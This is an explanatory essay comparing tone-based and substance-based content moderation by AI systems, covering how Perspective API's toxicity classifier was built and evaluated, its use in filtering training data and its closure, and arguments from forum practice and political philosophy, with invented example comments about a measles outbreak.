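# Tone-Based and Substance-Based Moderation by AI Systems

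## Tone, substance and how AI moderators score a comment

Content moderation means reviewing what people post on a website and deciding whether to keep it, make it harder to find or remove it. Newspapers, forums, gaming services and social networks receive more comments than their staff can read, so software does part of the sorting. The simplest tools check comments against lists of banned words. From the late 2010s, many sites used classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to put text into categories. Some sites now use general language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

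An AI moderator can judge a comment's tone, such as whether it is rude, angry, profane or insulting, and its substance, such as whether it contains a threat, a false medical claim or a demand that some group lose its rights. The two judgments often agree, since people who threaten others are usually rude. They differ when someone expresses a harmful idea politely or states a fact angrily. The main worry about moderating by tone is that it allows polite extremism and pseudoscience and removes angry but accurate comments.

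### Four comments on a measles outbreak

Imagine that a newspaper reports a measles outbreak and four readers respond. The comments are invented.

| Comment | Text | Tone | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous question | "My daughter had a fever for a day after her measles shot. Is that common, and should I call her doctor before the second dose?" | Polite | Acceptable |
| Angry correction | "For God's sake, the vaccine does not cause autism. The paper that started this bullshit was retracted in 2010. Stop spreading it, you're putting kids in hospital." | Rude | Accurate |
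| Courteous falsehood | "Thank you all for a thoughtful thread. I would gently ask parents to consider that this vaccine causes autism, and that catching measles naturally is safer." | Polite | False and dangerous |
| Rude attack | "Filthy migrants brought this here. Throw their brats out of our schools, and anyone who defends these vermin is an idiot." | Rude | Hostile to a group |

Tone is how a writer expresses a comment, including its courtesy, profanity, insults and anger. Substance is what the comment asserts, advocates or does to its target, whatever the wording. Incivility is rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, which some studies call impoliteness. Intolerance is substance that attacks the rights, equality or legitimacy of a group. The angry correction is uncivil but not intolerant, and the rude attack is both. If the attack's author dropped the insults and wrote that "it may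 be prudent for schools to decline migrant children", the comment would be civil but still intolerant.

Good faith, meaning honest engagement in a discussion, is separate from both tone and substance. Two people could post the courteous falsehood word for word. One is a frightened parent who came across the claim that morning and will read the replies. The other sells supplements, has pasted the same text into forty threads and has never answered a correction. Their comments have the same tone and substance, so a moderator can only infer good faith from conduct, such as whether a person responds to evidence or keeps asking a question after getting the answer. Courtesy is weak evidence of good faith because anyone can imitate it, and the person who wrote the angry correction may only want to get the facts right.

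### How a toxicity classifier works

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, set out the basic method in a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Only about 1% of comments in a random sample were attacks, too few for a program to learn from, so the researchers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. About 17% of those were attacks. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, then judged whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack or harassment, with at least ten workers judging each comment.

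The researchers labelled each comment with the share of workers who called it an attack, so a comment that seven in ten called an attack was labelled 0.7. Training on these shares produced a better model than training on the majority's verdict, because a comment that everyone condemns probably differs from one that splits the panel. The model analyzed short strings of characters, so it could handle the odd spellings common in swearing. Training adjusted its internal weights to bring its predictions close to the workers' labels. Given a new comment, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the share of workers who would call it an attack. It predicted a ten-person panel's verdict slightly better than the combined judgments of three workers did.

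This procedure doesn't check whether a comment's claims are true. The model predicts how readers will react to a comment, so its scores depend heavily on who the readers were and what they were asked. The Wikipedia workers agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Asking readers a different question also produces a different classifier. The dataset in *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) has separate labels for qualities such as hostility, sarcasm, condescension, dismissiveness and unfair generalisation. Most of these concern tone, but an unfair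 generalisation about migrants would concern substance.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017. This public service uses the method to return a toxicity score for each comment a website sends it. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, traced the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The team concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. Jigsaw's *How it Works* reflects this concern by defining a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

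The crowd workers who labelled Perspective's training data rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the published definition requires a toxic comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away, whereas raters could apply the label if either condition held.

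Of the four measles comments, the rude attack meets the definition on any reading. The angry correction very probably does too, because it is profane and scolding, even though it is accurate. The courteous question does not. A rater who knows the medicine might well call the courteous falsehood "unreasonable", but it contains no rude or disrespectful word. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research project behind Perspective, describes the toxicity model as scoring text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic, and a thank-you followed by a gentle suggestion is not much like those comments. The toxicity score is therefore mainly a measure of tone. It is a coarse measure because, as Rieder and Skop observe, the term "toxicity" does not separate trolling or intent to harm from justified outrage.

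Perspective also offers scores for narrower attributes, including insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Threats and identity attacks are closer to substance, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, later research mostly kept using the single toxicity score. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a multilingual successor to the service's earlier model, which processes text byte by byte to cope with misspellings, emoji and mixed languages. Its 38 million training records came from comments that sites had sent to the service. It was still trained to predict human annotators' judgments of toxicity.

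### From a score to a decision

A score has no effect until a site attaches an action to it, usually by choosing a threshold. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for a commenting system that many newspapers use, warns the writer and rejects any comment above a set score, by default 0.8. Jigsaw (2021) listed milder uses, including a prompt that invites the writer to rephrase before posting and a *New York Times* tool that moves some comments up the human moderators' queue and approves those most likely to pass. The gaming platform FACEIT issued warnings and bans, which users could appeal to a human moderator. A site can also downrank a comment, making it harder to find without removing it. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation, saying that machine-learning models will always make some mistakes.

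Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a toxicity score measures how certain the classifier is that a comment is toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not indicate more severe toxicity than a score of 0.5. How likely a comment with a given score is to be toxic also depends on how common toxic comments are on the site. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion far from that of most real discussions. On such a dataset, a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that the comment is toxic. On a site where only 1% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even, and Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 × 1/99, or about 0.04, which is roughly a 4% chance that the comment is toxic. This calculation assumes that the site's toxic and harmless comments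 otherwise resemble those in the dataset, and comments scoring well above 0.8 would be more likely to be toxic. Even so, a site has good reason to test a threshold on its own comments before rejecting any.

Testing an AI moderator means counting two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is an acceptable comment that the moderator flags, and a false negative is a violating comment that it misses. For example, if 50 out of 1,000 comments break the site's rule, and the moderator flags 60 comments, of which 40 are violations, it has made 20 false positives and 10 false negatives.

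- Precision, the share of flagged comments that violate the rule, is 40/60, or 0.67.
- Recall, the share of violating comments that the moderator flags, is 40/50, or 0.80.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73. It is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

Accuracy alone would make this moderator look better than it is. It judged 970 of 1,000 comments correctly, but a moderator that never flagged anything would get 950 right. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but reduces recall, and lowering the threshold does the reverse.

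Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, at which false positives and false negatives were about equal in number. Precision and recall were both 0.63, and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. Because the great majority of comments are harmless, even this low rate produces many false flags. Among 100,000 talk-page comments, about 900 would be attacks. The classifier would catch about 570 of them, miss 330 and wrongly flag about 340 harmless comments.

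All these measures depend on which rule the moderator is meant to apply. If the rule concerns only tone, a moderator that flags an angry correction and passes a polite falsehood has made no error. Under a substance rule, the first decision is a false positive and the second is a false negative. A two-score rule, which judges tone and substance separately, needs a separate error count for each. An F1 of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the people who labelled the test comments were looking for.

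### Perspective's spread and closure

Perspective was free, quick and simple to connect, and Google backed it. In 2016 the *New York Times* could open only about 10% of its articles to comments. Adams (2018), a Jigsaw product manager, wrote on Google's blog that Perspective had let the paper triple that number. The paper's community editor, quoted in Jigsaw's 2021 announcement, put the increase at "about a third", perhaps over a different period. *El País*, *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal* also used the service. Jigsaw counted 500 million requests a day in February 2021, and its *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* later reported almost two billion, from more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages.

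Perspective's definition of toxicity also affected how language models were trained. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company, used Perspective to filter C4, a large collection of web text, before training models on it. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection, a limit of 0.1 left 57%, and a limit of 0.05 left 22%. The resulting models produced less toxic text but became worse at handling text by and about marginalised groups. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, Google also used Perspective to identify toxic text in the training data of its PaLM 2 model, but gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. In the experiments of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), models trained on toxicity-filtered text generated less toxicity but were also worse at recognising it, a skill that moderation requires.

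Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques. Of the other 223, 83 compared Perspective with other detection systems, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. Many of the papers drew conclusions that the tool could not support. Some studies of hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models reported toxicity scores as though they measured those things directly. In one test the survey cites, on tweets from members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 against human coding of political incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. A toxicity score can therefore be a poor substitute for a purpose-built measure even of incivility, which is a matter of tone.

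Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without publishing a log of the changes, and researchers could not keep using an earlier version. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A similar rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark. Researchers could measure Perspective's errors on dialect and identity words but could not trace their causes, because Jigsaw had not documented who the annotators were. Some researchers used Perspective both to filter a model's training text and to grade the finished model, so the grading could not expose the filter's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published far more than its competitors, including evidence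 of its own model's biases, so the volume of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than closed tools.

The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. After that date, researchers will be unable to rerun studies that depended on the live scores. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a fixed record.

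### Moderators that follow a written rule

Many sites that lose Perspective will probably turn to language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a user asked whether to replace Perspective with a general language model, and the answer was yes.

A language-model moderator takes a written rule and a comment and judges whether the comment breaks the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model built for this purpose that also gives its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and a shop could write one about fake reviews. Older classifiers learn a rule from thousands of labeled examples, so changing the policy usually means collecting new labels and retraining, whereas a site using a language model can edit the written rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables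 developers to build safer AI* notes that classifiers are still faster and cheaper, which matters to a site with millions of comments a day.

A tone rule for the measles thread could read, "Flag any comment that insults another reader." A substance rule could read, "Flag any comment that makes a false medical claim likely to put a child at risk, or that would deny a group equal treatment, however polite the wording." The substance rule covers polite falsehoods, which Perspective's definition covers only through the word "unreasonable". Under a two-score rule, the model would score each comment on both tone and substance, and the site would decide what to do with a comment that fails only one. How well language models keep the two judgments separate needs to be tested, and a model without access to an account's history is as poorly placed as Perspective to judge good faith.

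Giving a language model written rules does not solve the problem with definitions that Hartmann and colleagues found in Perspective. They note that whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. A site that asks a language model to remove "disrespectful or toxic comments" is using a more capable model to apply much the same rule as Perspective.

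## The case for policing tone

A tone rule will leave some polite falsehoods up. Defenders accept this because they distrust the alternative, in which a moderator decides which opinions people may express. Most of their argument comes from forums with human moderators, but much of it applies to software too.

### Judging manner instead of opinion

A rule against insults treats a forum member who wants to close the border the same as one who wants to open it, and a moderator can enforce it without having any view on immigration. One participant in *Is it hypocritical for free speech advocates to moderate comments*, a thread on Boing Boing's forum, reasoned this way about a troublesome user. The participant wrote that the user "can have whatever opinions he wants" and that the real problem was that he gave no thought to his audience.

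Enforcing a substance rule takes more judgment than enforcing a tone rule. Econlib's *content moderation is difficult* divides moderation into two decisions. The first is how much objectionable material to tolerate. A site might remove the worst 25% of posts, for example, or only the worst 10%. The second is which posts count as the worst, and the moderator's politics affect that choice. People on the left, for instance, tend to be more offended by fascism and anti-black racism.

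Even an unbiased moderator will sometimes be wrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made this point in Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019), where he listed opinions that many of his readers would find offensive or absurd. He wrote that opinions like these had sometimes won over entire cultures, and that through most of history anyone who trusted the consensus would have been badly wrong. Following Voltaire, Mill and Popper, he favoured letting everyone speak and then trying to work out the truth. Moderators who remove false claims will occasionally remove a true one, and they may never find out, because they have also removed the discussion that could have exposed the mistake. Software makes this worse because a single language model could make the same mistake about a disputed question on every site that used it, whereas volunteers on different forums disagree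 with one another.

The argument is weaker where the evidence is settled. A moderator doesn't need unusual wisdom to know that the measles vaccine does not cause autism.

Governments have a further reason to avoid ruling on opinions, because a public body that deletes its residents' views can be accused of censorship. *This is a Civilized Place for Discussion*, the forum rules of Kendall County, Illinois, discourages personal attacks and "responding to a post's tone instead of its actual content", so residents are expected to argue about substance and leave manners to the moderators.

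### Saying the same thing politely

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds, Rule 2 forbids rudeness and hostility. Under the rule, as quoted in *Thread With Caution* (2022), a rude comment will be removed "even if the rest of it is solid", and "They started it" is no excuse. Someone whose comment is removed for rudeness can delete the insult and post the argument again, which usually isn't possible under a substance rule because the argument itself was the violation.

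A rewrite of the angry correction from the measles thread could keep every fact: "The vaccine does not cause autism. The journal retracted the paper behind that claim in 2010, and repeating it puts children in hospital." No rewrite would make the courteous falsehood acceptable under a rule against dangerous medical claims. In *Does civilized discourse entail tone policing?*, a debate on the website of the forum software Discourse, one participant gave a similar pair of examples. In one, the writer politely asks Bob how he reconciles his point B with points C and D, and in the other, the writer makes the same objection while swearing at Bob and asking whether his mother dropped him on his head.

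The Motte's *Rules*, written for a political discussion forum, include a test for tone. A comment probably needed different wording if its author could have found a version that "preserves the core meaning but dramatically reduces the antagonism". The rules acknowledge that this can feel silly, and they recommend padding such as "I think" and "in my experience" if it helps a reader not take a statement personally.

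Tone rules are clear in easy cases, but incivility is very hard to define, as the journalism professor Gina Masullo told the magazine Undark. Software can search for profanity, yet only a small share of uncivil language contains any. A participant in the Discourse debate offered the sentence "Bless your heart, you contradict point C with point D." It is civil on its face but condescending, and a moderator who removes it will seem to have a flimsy reason. The Motte's moderators concede that their rules are "very subjective" and that each of them judges comments a little differently.

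A site could make its tone rule more predictable by banning only a list of named insults, but it would then miss most contempt. Substance rules have unclear cases too, so defenders of tone rules do better to argue that mistakes do less harm under a tone rule, because a writer who misjudges the limit can usually reword the post and try again.

### Civility as a condition of democracy

Defenders also argue that people cannot govern themselves by discussion unless they treat one another civilly. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to philosophers including John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, for whom civility involves listening to other people and trying to see things from their point of view.

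In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described a duty of mutual respect, which requires people to consider how a situation looks to others given their aims, and to give reasons when their actions affect others' interests. He included small courtesies because they show awareness of another person's feelings. He based the duty on people's need for self-respect, meaning confidence that their aims are worth pursuing, which few can keep when those around them show them contempt. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in an open discussion where the better argument decides. On either view, insults do damage even when the insulted person is wrong. They make disagreement unpleasant, so people may stop speaking even though nobody has answered their arguments. Bluesky's *Building Healthier Social Media* (2025) makes a practical version of this argument, saying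 that "harassment, vitriol, and bad-faith behavior" degrade conversation on the network.

Teresa Bejan, in *Mere Civility* (2017), traces the argument back to the religious quarrels of the seventeenth century. Thomas Hobbes thought that disagreement itself gives offence and wanted people to keep quiet about divisive subjects. John Locke hoped for real goodwill between opponents. Roger Williams, who founded Rhode Island, thought many of his neighbours were damned and told them so, but he kept talking with them and defended their freedom of worship. Bejan prefers Williams's minimal standard, because people can meet it without respecting each other's beliefs. A moderator who followed Williams would remove far less than one who followed Locke.

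Alexander based his defense of civility on mutual restraint rather than respect. In a 2014 essay that Slate Star Codex Abridged reposted, he answered a critic who compared rhetorical tactics to bullets and wanted his own side to use them as well as it could. Alexander replied that fear of punishment alone cannot hold a society together, since people can sometimes do harm without being caught. They also need a social contract under which each side holds back. This contract is fragile when one side suspects the other of cheating, and a moderator who enforces courtesy on everyone gives both sides some assurance.

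These arguments do not support every tone rule, because being polite is not the same as respecting others as equals. Pradel and colleagues report Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse's view that people can be civil without a gentle, pacifying tone, but must be committed to their opponents' political equality. Zizi Papacharissi also distinguishes bad manners, which may be harmless, from attacks on social groups, which set democracy back.

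By that standard, the polite suggestion in the measles thread that schools should decline migrant children fails badly, because it would deny those children equal treatment. The angry correction does much better, because it is harsh about a claim and gives the reader a reason to drop it. The democratic argument therefore supports removing personal contempt, such as telling people they are too stupid to take part, but offers little support for removing profanity or anger. It also supports at least one substance rule, a rule against intolerance.

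### r/TheMotte and r/theschism

Most forums with courtesy rules also restrict substance. r/AskHistorians requires users to "behave with courtesy" and has a separate rule against racist or bigoted comments. According to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), that forum's moderators wanted civil discussion of unpopular views but permanently banned users who wrote hate posts. *MoMoE* (2025), which describes a framework for AI-assisted moderation, puts r/politics's rules against personal attacks and against hateful speech under one heading, "Civility and Respect", so readers who see only the heading can't tell that it covers both tone and substance.

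r/TheMotte relied on manner much more heavily. It grew out of a Reddit forum for Slate Star Codex readers, whose moderators had moved all arguments about politics, race and gender into a single "culture war" thread. The thread soon drew thousands of comments a week. Six volunteers removed spam, slurs, trolling and abuse, and Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that this left "people honestly and civilly arguing for their opinions".

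In Alexander's reader survey, 51% of the thread's participants placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre. This suggests that a courtesy rule can attract people from both sides, although it doesn't show how many comments came from each. Few participants were ordinary conservatives, and only about 14% viewed Donald Trump even somewhat favourably. He also checked ten random comments and judged four neutral, three liberal and three conservative, but that sample is too small to settle complaints that the thread leaned right.

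In early 2019, after critics had harassed him over the thread, Alexander asked the moderators to close it. They moved it to r/TheMotte, as Aaronson reported in *De-sneering my life*. The new forum left Reddit for its own website in 2022. Its announcement, which Reagle quotes in *Community fission*, included a complaint that Reddit had removed a comment discussing the meaning of various types of parentheses. This probably referred to the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names.

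People sometimes describe r/TheMotte as a forum that judged tone and not content. The successor site's written rules come close to that description but don't state it explicitly. Under those rules, members should be kind, avoid sarcasm and be no more antagonistic than their argument requires. They should not report comments merely because they disagree with them, and the section on content disclaims any intention "to suppress anything that people might want to post".

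Other requirements go beyond tone. Members must represent their opponents' views fairly and avoid posting constantly on a single subject. The guidelines for The Motte's culture war thread also prohibit sweeping generalisations that vilify a group. Members must also provide evidence in proportion to how "partisan and inflammatory" a claim is, a rule that is hard to apply neutrally. They will not find a claim inflammatory if most of them already believe it, so newcomers with unusual opinions may have to supply more evidence than regulars.

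In their rules, the moderators also reject the idea that moderation could be objective enough for a robot to do. They say they override more than 90% of user reports, and they keep a catch-all rule against being "egregiously obnoxious" for people who obey the letter of the other rules. A toxicity classifier could enforce only a small part of this system. A language model could apply more of it, but would need to see members' past comments to enforce the rule against single-subject posting.

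Alexander imagined an advocate of paedophilia who uses no slurs and writes as politely as anyone else, and concluded that no fair moderation policy would give a moderator an excuse to delete the posts. The Motte allowed posts denying the Holocaust, and its members have debated what to do about them. One member suggested a quota, arguing that the subject crowded out others. Crowding is one of the few objections available under rules that do not require moderators to decide whether a claim is true.

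Some members left r/TheMotte over posts that were hostile without being especially rude. In 2020 a member called TracingWoodgrains and another user founded r/theschism. According to a participant in *With TracingWoodgrains*, a later thread on The Motte, TracingWoodgrains objected to members who wrote that they did not want to share a country with liberals, and to dehumanising language about criminals, such as calling robbers "scum" and "rabid dogs". Much of the argument concerned Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three people, two of them fatally, during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. In a short history in The Motte's *Thought this would be useful*, a member calls r/theschism "an explicit political schism", whereas r/TheMotte had separated from its parent forum to protect Alexander.

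In *Small-Scale Question Sunday for May 26, 2024* (2024), TracingWoodgrains wrote that The Motte's stated purpose was to be a respectful meeting place for people with different biases, but that in practice it served people who disliked progressives and wanted to talk politics. He thought anyone who did not share that dislike would eventually be disappointed. He found it painful to watch a crowd in his "digital hometown" cheer a member who wanted nothing to do with people like him. Another participant answered that nobody had yelled in that exchange and that it is normal to want a country that respects one's values. A third, writing as a moderator, defended the forum's tone policing because "words (and their resonance) matter".

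These recollections come from people on different sides of a quarrel, and they do not establish how many members left or why. They do illustrate how a forum can keep a discussion courteous while some members conclude that they are unwelcome. Someone who calmly tells others that he would rather not share a country with them might break no rule about manners, but he is hardly treating them as equals.

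### Does a neutral rule affect everyone equally?

A ban on profanity can change which opinions readers see, even though it doesn't mention any opinion. Suppose that in a town forum's thread about police stops, 20% of comments from residents whom the police have stopped contain profanity, compared with 4% of comments from everyone else. The ban would remove five times as large a share of the first group's comments, even if moderators applied it perfectly. If few of those writers posted again, the thread would make the town look happier with its police than it is.

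People also differ in what they consider rude, and researchers have found that classifiers flag some dialects more than others. Masullo told Undark that making civility the goal tends to favour the powerful, who define what is appropriate. Pradel and colleagues note the related objection that marginalised groups have used incivility to win freedom and equality. A participant in *Does civilized discourse entail tone policing?* described how a skilled writer can exploit a civility rule by provoking an opponent with remarks that stay just inside the limit. When the opponent loses patience and crosses it, the moderator removes only the reply.

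Moderators can also enforce a fair rule unfairly. *Discourse Norms* describes newcomers who express a locally unpopular idea and are insulted for it. The moderators should restrain those doing the insulting, but they often act against the newcomers instead. Software that ignores who wrote a comment would avoid this favouritism, though it would keep any biases in its training data.

Defenders reply that substance rules also burden some groups more than others. In *Why I'm leaving discuss.python.org*, a dispute among users of the Python programming language, one participant complained that concern for groups of people covers only those on an "approved list". In the Discourse debate, someone asked whether a forum that bans "SJW", a mocking term for social justice activists, as a pejorative would also ban "racist" and "sexist". Another participant objected that excusing rudeness from marginalised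 people would force moderators to take sides in political battles. These are complaints rather than measurements, but the difficulty is real because someone has to decide which groups a substance rule protects and which claims count as attacks on them.

A biased substance rule can keep an opinion off a site altogether, while an uneven tone rule mostly makes some people rewrite more than others. An angry correction needs little rewriting, and a moderator could even do it. One participant in the Discourse debate proposed that moderators respond to a profane complaint about the harassment of women by agreeing that the problem is real, editing out the profanity and inviting the writer to continue. The burden is greater for people writing in a second language or an unfamiliar register, and for anyone whose anger is part of the message.

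## The case for policing substance

Supporters of substance rules also appeal to democracy, but they worry less about rudeness than about exclusion. They see heated talk as part of democratic life, because people can shout at one another about taxes and still accept that everyone in the argument has a right to be there. They object to intolerance, however calmly expressed, because it denies some people that right, as when someone proposes that a group should lose the vote.

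### Rudeness and exclusion

Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, developed the distinction in a study of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. She thought scholars had confused civility with etiquette. In her example, a driver who cuts someone off is inconsiderate but does no lasting damage to the common good. In her view, people harm democracy when they threaten democratic government, deny others their freedoms or stereotype social groups. She called bad manners "impoliteness" and kept "incivility" for these graver offences. Most later studies use "incivility" for bad manners, and her graver category is close to what they call intolerance.

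Two coders read 268 messages from ten political newsgroups, many of them about the war in Kosovo. They counted a message as intolerant if its writer even once threatened democracy, stereotyped people or threatened others' rights. A separate checklist for rudeness included name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm and typing in capitals. The coders found 59 rude messages and 38 intolerant ones, including fewer than 20 that were both.

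More than two-thirds of the rude messages were direct insults to another participant, while two-thirds of the intolerant attacks were aimed at people outside the conversation, such as political leaders and ethnic groups. A rule that protects participants from one another could easily miss these attacks, because the targets are not there to complain.

Papacharissi also noticed that rude writers often apologised after an argument had calmed down, while intolerant writers never did. One person posted a long white supremacist manifesto, the "New Albany Declaration", that contained no rude words. She called this "impeccable incivility" and found it more alarming than swearing, which at least shows some human feeling. Her observations come from only 20 threads, so they are better evidence that rudeness and intolerance can occur separately than of how often they do.

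### Incivility and intolerance in Brazil

*Beyond Incivility* (Rossini, 2022) examined the distinction with far more data. Its definition of incivility covers only what a writer could remove without changing the substance, which resembles the rewriting test that defenders of tone rules use. One of its examples of intolerance is the opinion that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, which denies a group its political rights however it is worded. Rossini also counts racism, violent threats, harassment and offensive stereotypes as intolerance.

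Rossini studied comments on 157 political stories that Portal UOL, Brazil's largest news portal, shared on Facebook on randomly chosen days between February and July 2015. She collected each story's comments from both Facebook and the original news site to compare the discussions. She sampled 12,330 of about 55,000 comments, in consecutive runs so that the coders could follow each discussion. Two coders recorded separately whether a comment was uncivil, was intolerant, disagreed with earlier comments or gave a reason for its opinion. They did not judge the quality of the reasons.

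About 38% of the comments were uncivil and 8% were intolerant, but only about one in nine uncivil comments was also intolerant. A site that removed every uncivil comment would therefore have removed roughly eight tolerant comments for each intolerant one, and would have missed the nearly half of intolerant comments that were civil in tone.

Rossini then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of one feature change with another while holding other recorded features constant. The odds that a comment was uncivil were about 30% higher when it expressed disagreement. The odds that a comment gave reasons were about 61% higher if it was uncivil and 21% lower if it was intolerant. Incivility was also less common in direct replies, so much of the rudeness probably concerned politicians or events rather than other commenters. Papacharissi found the opposite in her newsgroups, so the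 pattern may depend on the forum. Intolerance was more likely under stories about minorities and activists.

Rossini expected less intolerance where people disagreed, on the theory that people voice extreme views when they think everyone around them agrees. Her regression showed no significant link between disagreement and intolerance, although her abstract and conclusion still describe intolerance as typical of homogeneous discussions. In abortion debates on Twitter in Ireland and the United States, intolerant users did mostly write among people who agreed with them, which is consistent with her theory.

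The odds of intolerance were about 43% higher on Facebook than on the news sites, but the sites had moderators and the Facebook page had no systematic moderation, so deletions may explain part of the difference. Rossini's data give good evidence that uncivil comments often contain the disagreement and reasons that a political discussion needs. She did not test how either kind of comment affects readers, and she bases her claim that intolerance is more harmful on democratic theory.

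### Civility and power

*Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse?* (Oh and Downey, 2025) criticises Perspective from a radical democratic standpoint. Radical democrats judge public debate by whether people with little power can take part on equal terms, and they regard conflict as a normal part of it. Oh and Downey therefore think that rudeness and disrespect are the wrong things for Perspective to detect.

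In a shorter conference version, Oh and Downey (2024) acknowledge Rawls's argument that civility helps people who disagree to live together. They counter it with the sociologist Norbert Elias's view that elites decide what counts as civil and use the rules to exclude people they consider morally inferior. A minister's adviser who dislikes a policing policy can write a measured memo and expect an answer, but a resident whose five polite letters about it went unanswered has less reason to stay measured. The political theorist Linda Zerilli has suggested that when citizens shout, those in power may not be listening. People can then use incivility to show how serious a grievance is and to force others to pay attention.

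Oh and Downey conclude that AI should not regulate incivility. They see good reasons to regulate hate speech, because it attacks the equal standing of people who already face discrimination. But before a site relies on AI to do this, they would require it to show that its system reliably identifies hate speech, including hate speech without slurs or extreme emotion.

Researchers tested Perspective on more than 1.8 million tweets from Ireland's 2018 constitutional debate about abortion and more than six million American tweets about abortion from 2020. They used word lists to identify incivility and intolerance, and software to infer each writer's gender and position on abortion. Perspective's scores tracked incivility more closely than intolerance, and tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights received higher scores than others.

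These scores alone don't show that Perspective silenced anyone. The software may also have guessed some writers' gender wrongly. If women and supporters of abortion rights swore more in these debates, their higher scores could even be accurate measurements of tone. Oh and Downey would still object, because they oppose penalising that tone at all.

A site that ignored all incivility would leave up many of the insults that drive people such as Gamergate's targets out of discussions. A substance rule can cover some of these insults if it follows Rossini in counting harassment as intolerance. But if a hundred strangers each call a woman stupid in one afternoon, a moderator that reads one comment at a time would miss the harassment, because each comment alone is only rude.

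Oh and Downey also want moderators to consider who is speaking, so that LGBTQ+ people can reclaim a slur that others use against them. Software would have to infer users' identities, which it often does badly, or users would have to disclose them. Impostors could claim to belong to a protected group, and activists under authoritarian governments have good reasons to hide who they are.

### Anger as a fitting response

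There is a case for leaving angry speech alone even when it is not politically useful. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) starts with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the novelist James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. Baldwin described what slavery and its aftermath had done to black Americans. Buckley agreed that the situation was "dastardly" but asked what anyone should do about it, and he warned that a radical confrontation would end in a fight. Srinivasan calls this the counterproductivity critique, the argument that people should not get angry because anger will make their situation worse.

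She grants that it often will, but replies that anger can be counterproductive and still apt, meaning that it fits what happened. For anger to be apt, there must be a genuine moral violation, and the angry person must know about it and be angry because of it and in proportion to it. Whether it does any good is a separate question. If an unfaithful lover says "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more", he may be right about the consequences, but he has avoided the question of whether he did wrong.

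Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who knew about every injustice and always acted correctly, but felt nothing, would be missing something. By showing anger, people also call on others to share their judgment that something is wrong. People who would suffer for showing apt anger must choose between responding fittingly to an injustice and protecting themselves. She calls this forced choice "affective injustice", and thinks it falls mostly on people who already suffer other injustices.

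A moderator who asks a writer to keep the facts and drop the anger might say that this forbids only expressing anger, not feeling it. Srinivasan answers that for many people a raised voice is part of being angry, and they could not separate the two without long retraining. She extends the point to rhetoric, since for speakers such as Baldwin and Malcolm X, getting angry seems to have included finding the words to express it.

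This part of her argument is less convincing for typed comments, because a person can shout at a screen and then type a calm sentence. Her point about communication applies better. The polite version of the angry correction in the measles thread keeps the facts but loses most of the accusation against the people spreading the false claim. That loss is a drawback of a tone rule, though a site might accept it to keep other people in the discussion. Srinivasan doesn't argue that apt anger outweighs everything else.

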